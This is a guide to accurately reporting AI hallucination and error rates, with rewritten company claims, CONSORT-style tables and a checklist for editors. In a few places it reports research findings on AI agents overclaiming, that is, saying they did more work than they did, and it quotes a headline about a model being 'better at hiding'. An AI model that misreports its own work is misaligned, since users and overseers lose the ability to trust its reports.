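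When several graders mark the same work, a writer needs to take particular care to say what a percentage is a share of and how many graders had to agree. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed each of 1,602 attempts by AI agents to carry out real scientific requests. One fault they looked for was overclaiming, such as an agent saying it had done more than it had. The judges found overclaiming in 31.4% of their individual assessments. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of the attempts, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. The same results could therefore be reported as "agents overclaim 13% of the time" or "agents overclaim 54% of the time".

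### What to cut first

Most abstracts and news stories have room for only one line:

**[New system] made [kind of error] in [new rate] of [unit] on [kind of questions], down from [baseline rate] for [old system].**

The SimpleQA result could be written as "gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of hard factual questions wrongly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, but declined to answer about half."

| Part | When a writer can drop it |
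| --- | --- |
| Relative reduction | First, as long as both rates are there |
| Share of questions declined | If it was small, or about the same for both systems |
| Settings and tools | If they match what most readers use |
| Kind of questions | If they resemble ordinary use, which is what readers will assume |
| Baseline rate | Only if the sentence doesn't compare the system with an older one |
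| New rate, and what it is a share of | Never, if the tester has published it |

The relative reduction is the first figure to cut, because readers can calculate it from the two rates. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of medical trials, similarly argues that the rate in each group, plus either the relative or the absolute effect, can fully convey the result.

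For a small test, counts such as "12 errors in 300 answers, down from 24" are better than percentages because they show that the test was small.

Low rates need a decimal place. If a rate falls from 1.4% to 0.6%, rounding to whole numbers turns both into 1% and hides a reduction of more than half.

### Seven claims, rewritten

Two of these claims are invented, and the others come from companies or news reports.

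| Original | What a reader could wrongly conclude | Better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers are "~45% less likely to contain a factual error" | Errors are now uncommon | In OpenAI's test on typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5's fast model with web search made a major factual error in 11.6% of answers, down from 20.6% for GPT-4o. |
| GPT-5.5 Instant makes "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" | Everyday users will see half as many errors | OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. It didn't give either model's error rate in the announcement. |
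| GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" | Half of the false statements in any conversation have gone | When GPT-6 Astra failed to answer a hard question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Otherwise it declined or was partly right. |
| GPT-6 Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%" | About 1 answer in 24 contains something false | GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 4.2% on an internal OpenAI benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't define the benchmark in its launch post, but it probably covers only false statements about the model's own abilities. |
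| GPT-5.3 Instant reduces hallucinations "by up to 26.8%" | Most users will see a reduction of about a quarter | OpenAI reports that hallucination rates fell by between 9.6% and 26.8%, depending on the questions and on whether the model could search the web. |
| "Zero hallucinations in testing" (invented, for a test of 100 answers) | The product doesn't hallucinate | We found no errors in 100 answers, so the true rate on questions like these could be as high as 3%. |
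| "OpenAI's new model is wrong half the time" (invented) | Half of ChatGPT's answers are false | GPT-6 Astra got about one in five hard questions wrong when it couldn't search the web. |

The third claim and the last one come from the same test by Artificial Analysis (2026). "Half as much" makes the result sound too good and "wrong half the time" makes it sound too bad, because both leave out what the 51% is a share of. The "one in five" in the better version is an estimate from other published scores, so it needs "about".

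The Next Web reported the 12.2% and 4.2% correctly, but the phrase "its hallucination rate" presented the score on one benchmark as a property of the model. Writing "its score on an internal hallucination test" instead would have fixed most of the problem.

The rewritten GPT-5.5 Instant claim is less impressive than the original because it includes the fact that the announcement didn't give the rates. Writers who feel this is unfair to OpenAI, which published the rates in a chart elsewhere, can read them off the chart and use those instead, as long as they say the figures are approximate.

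*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) words a result from a hard test well. It warns that its rates "should not be generalized to all agentic tasks" and explains what made the tasks hard. The agents had to review large collections of files in nested folders for faults that a single keyword search wouldn't reveal. Simpler collections didn't reliably make them overclaim. The explanation is more useful than the warning because it lets someone with a small, tidy project see that their own agent will probably overclaim less often.

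### When only one figure is available

If a company publishes only a relative reduction, the writer should first check the system card and its charts for the rates. If they aren't there, this pattern works:

**[Company] reports [reduction] fewer [errors] than [old system] on [questions], but hasn't published either system's error rate.**

The writer shouldn't add words about frequency, such as "rare" or "minor", because a reduction doesn't show how often the model still hallucinates. An example can help readers see that the actual rates are missing, but they may remember a single example as the result. Two examples are safer: "A 50% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 10%, or from 1% to 0.5%."

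If only the absolute rate is available, the writer should give it without implying a trend. For example, "8.9% of GPT-5.5's answers about politics and current events contained a false claim" is enough. "Only 8.9%" would suggest that the rate is low, and "still 8.9%" that it should have fallen further. "Now 8.9%" implies a change, but the test included no earlier GPT model for comparison.

A writer who finds an older rate from a different test shouldn't use it to calculate the missing reduction. The two rates belong in separate sentences, with a note that they come from different tests.

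Sometimes a company says only that a model makes "significantly fewer" errors. A writer can report the claim but should add that the company gave no numbers.

### Common words and the evidence they need

| Word | What a writer claims by using it | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduces | The new system has a lower error rate than the old one | Results for both systems on the same questions, with a confidence interval for the reduction that excludes zero |
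| Halves | The new rate is close to 50% of the old one | The same, from a test large enough to rule out a much smaller reduction |
| Rarely | Errors are below some threshold in the use described | A stated threshold, and a rate on similar questions whose upper limit is below it |
| More reliable | The system performs more consistently, and its failures are more predictable or less serious | Repeated runs, reworded questions and a record of how serious the failures were |
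| Up to | This is the best of several results | The other results, or at least the lowest |
| Eliminates | A particular kind of error can no longer happen | A design that makes the error impossible, since a test can't prove it |
| Hallucination-free | The product never makes a false or unsupported statement | No test could establish this, so the writer should name the narrower promise instead |

"Halves" needs more evidence than many writers expect. A fall from 24 errors to 12 in 300 answers supports only "made half as many errors in a small test", because the true reduction could be as small as 2%. With ten times as many answers and errors, "roughly halves" is fair.

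A vendor can sometimes justify "eliminates" for a narrow type of error. Suppose a legal research tool can name a case, even in its ordinary text, only by picking it from a database that contains only real cases. The vendor could accurately say the tool "eliminates invented citations", but not that it "eliminates hallucinations", because it could still misdescribe a real case.

"More reliable" is a different and broader claim than "makes fewer errors". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns against assuming that better accuracy means better reliability. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly.

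Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of questions wrong. One always fails on questions about pensions, so its owner can send those to a person. The other fails on different questions each time, even when users ask the same things, so its owner can't tell which questions to send. Most people would call the first more reliable, even though the error rates are the same. The Princeton researchers also point out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for an agent that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

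Words that rank models can mislead too. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, analysed more than 1,000 comparisons between leading models on ten public leaderboards. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average was ahead by a meaningful margin, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would keep its lead if a few datasets were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. On one well-known language model test, the top two averages differed by only 0.08%.

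Oh recommends "ranks first on this benchmark" over "state-of-the-art", but admits that readers may take even the plainer phrase as a claim of general superiority. A writer reporting on hallucinations can avoid that misreading by giving the rates: "Model A had the lowest error rate of the ten models tested, at 12%, followed by Model B at 12.4%."

### What medical researchers have to report

Medicine has had formal rules for reporting results like these for decades. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for articles about randomised trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report both the absolute and the relative effect, with confidence intervals, for an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, such as a heart attack.

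*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that neither the relative nor the absolute measure gives a complete picture alone, because readers tend to overestimate an effect from the relative figure, and the absolute difference depends on baseline risk, which varies between populations.

The guide's model layout comes from a trial of early treatment for premature babies. The same layout works for a hallucination test, with invented figures here:

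| Outcome | Delayed treatment, or old model | Early treatment, or new model | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babies who died or still needed oxygen at their due date | 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) | 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | −6.3 (−9.9 to −2.7) |
| Answers with an error | 240 of 3,000 (8.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.62) | −4.0 (−5.2 to −2.8) |

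A risk ratio is the new rate divided by the old one, so 0.84 means a relative reduction of 16%. The first row shows that early treatment helped and that nearly a third of the babies still had a bad outcome.

Several other CONSORT rules would improve reports about hallucinations:

- Authors should give confidence intervals for the effect itself. A common error is to give one for each group and none for the difference between them.
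- They should report every outcome they planned to measure, including the unimpressive ones. A company that tests a model on four sets of prompts would then publish all four results.
- For harms, they should make clear whether they are counting patients with at least one event or the total number of events. The same distinction separates answers with an error from false claims.
- If they looked for harms and found none, they should say so and give the number of patients at risk.

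The rules apply to short summaries too. Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025) say in *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist* that an abstract should include the main result for each group, the size of the effect and its precision.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a CONSORT guide for a particular type of trial, quotes a sentence that gives the counts, rates, relative and absolute differences, and uncertainty for a comparison of two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. In one group, 2,459 of 13,415 patients (18.3%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5%) in the other. The risk ratio was 1.05 and the difference was 0.93 percentage points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. "5% more deaths" would have been accurate, but would have sounded more alarming and hidden the possibility that there was no real difference.

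Most medical researchers don't follow the advice to give both measures. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that 8% did, and concluded that journals should either encourage the rule more strongly or relax it. A checklist evidently changes little unless editors insist on it. For AI announcements, a realistic minimum would be the two rates and the number of answers.

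### Guidance for AI evaluations

Guidance on reporting AI tests is newer and more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims, and not generalising beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure. This advice is good but leaves more to the writer's judgement than CONSORT's rule about absolute and relative effects.

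NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. "The model got 12 of these 300 questions wrong" describes the fixed set, so it needs no allowance for which questions the testers chose. Switching to the present tense, as in "The model gets 4% of tax questions wrong", turns the test result into a prediction about all such questions, which needs a confidence interval and a reason to think the 300 were typical.

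NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives best practices from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they start, partly because the definition limits what they can claim. A team that defines its target as "invented case citations" can't announce a low rate of "hallucinations". The document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which probably rules out many hallucination tests.

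Oh argues that AI conferences should make honest wording a condition of publication, as medical journals did. Researchers who describe their results modestly are at a disadvantage if their rivals don't, so few will change on their own. Companies have the same problem. A vendor that advertises "wrong in 6% of answers, down from 12%" may lose customers to one that advertises "50% fewer errors", even if the second product is worse. Buyers can counter this by asking every vendor for the same figures.

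### Is the full wording too long?

The obvious objection is that nobody can fit all this into a headline. Three sentences certainly won't fit, but both rates often will:

- OpenAI says GPT-5 cuts factual errors by 45%
- OpenAI test: GPT-5 makes major errors in 12% of answers, down from 21%

The second headline has 70 characters and the first has 44. The extra length is a real drawback, but The Next Web's headline about GPT-6 Astra, "OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks and admits it is better at hiding", has 72. The writer can explain in the article that the 12% is for the fast model with web search.

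If a headline has room for only one number, the new rate is usually the better choice. Readers can tell from "GPT-5 makes major errors in 12% of answers" how careful to be, though not whether the model has improved. A headline with no numbers can also be accurate if it keeps to the comparison, as in "GPT-5 makes fewer errors than GPT-4o, OpenAI says". The rates should then be in the first paragraph, because some readers will stop there.

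A better objection is that too many qualifications make a text hard to read. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked language models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers. The models added many qualifications when the prompt asked them to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two PhD students checked 60 of these qualifications against the original papers. Both judged 36 to be redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

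Four other students read GPT-6 Astra's versions and rated the heavily qualified ones 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, and the ones it had only polished 5.75. Four readers are too few to prove much, and the versions differed in other ways. Still, AI reviewers had the opposite preference and gave lower scores when the researchers removed the qualifications. A writer who asks a chatbot to check a sentence about hallucinations should therefore expect it to suggest caveats, and should keep only those that tell readers something new.

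Facts about the test are usually shorter and more informative than disclaimers. "These results may not generalise to all settings" would be true of almost any test, but "on 300 questions about US tax law" lets a reader in Spain see that the result may not apply to them.

### A checklist for editors and reviewers

Oh suggests that reviewers ask whether the wording of a claim accurately reflects the reported statistics. For a claim about hallucinations, an editor can break this down into more specific questions:

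1. Can readers tell how often the new system still makes errors, and what that figure is a share of?
2. Can they tell who ran the test and what kind of questions it used?
3. If the sentence compares two systems, do both rates come from the same test, with the same tools?
4. If a rate is missing, has the writer said so?
5. Does "hallucination" cover more here than the testers counted?
6. Did one system decline many more questions than the other?
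7. Is the figure the best of several results?
8. How many answers did the testers check, and could chance explain the difference?
9. Is there evidence for words like "halves", "rarely" and "more reliable"?
10. Would someone who saw only the headline expect far more or far fewer errors in everyday use than the evidence supports?
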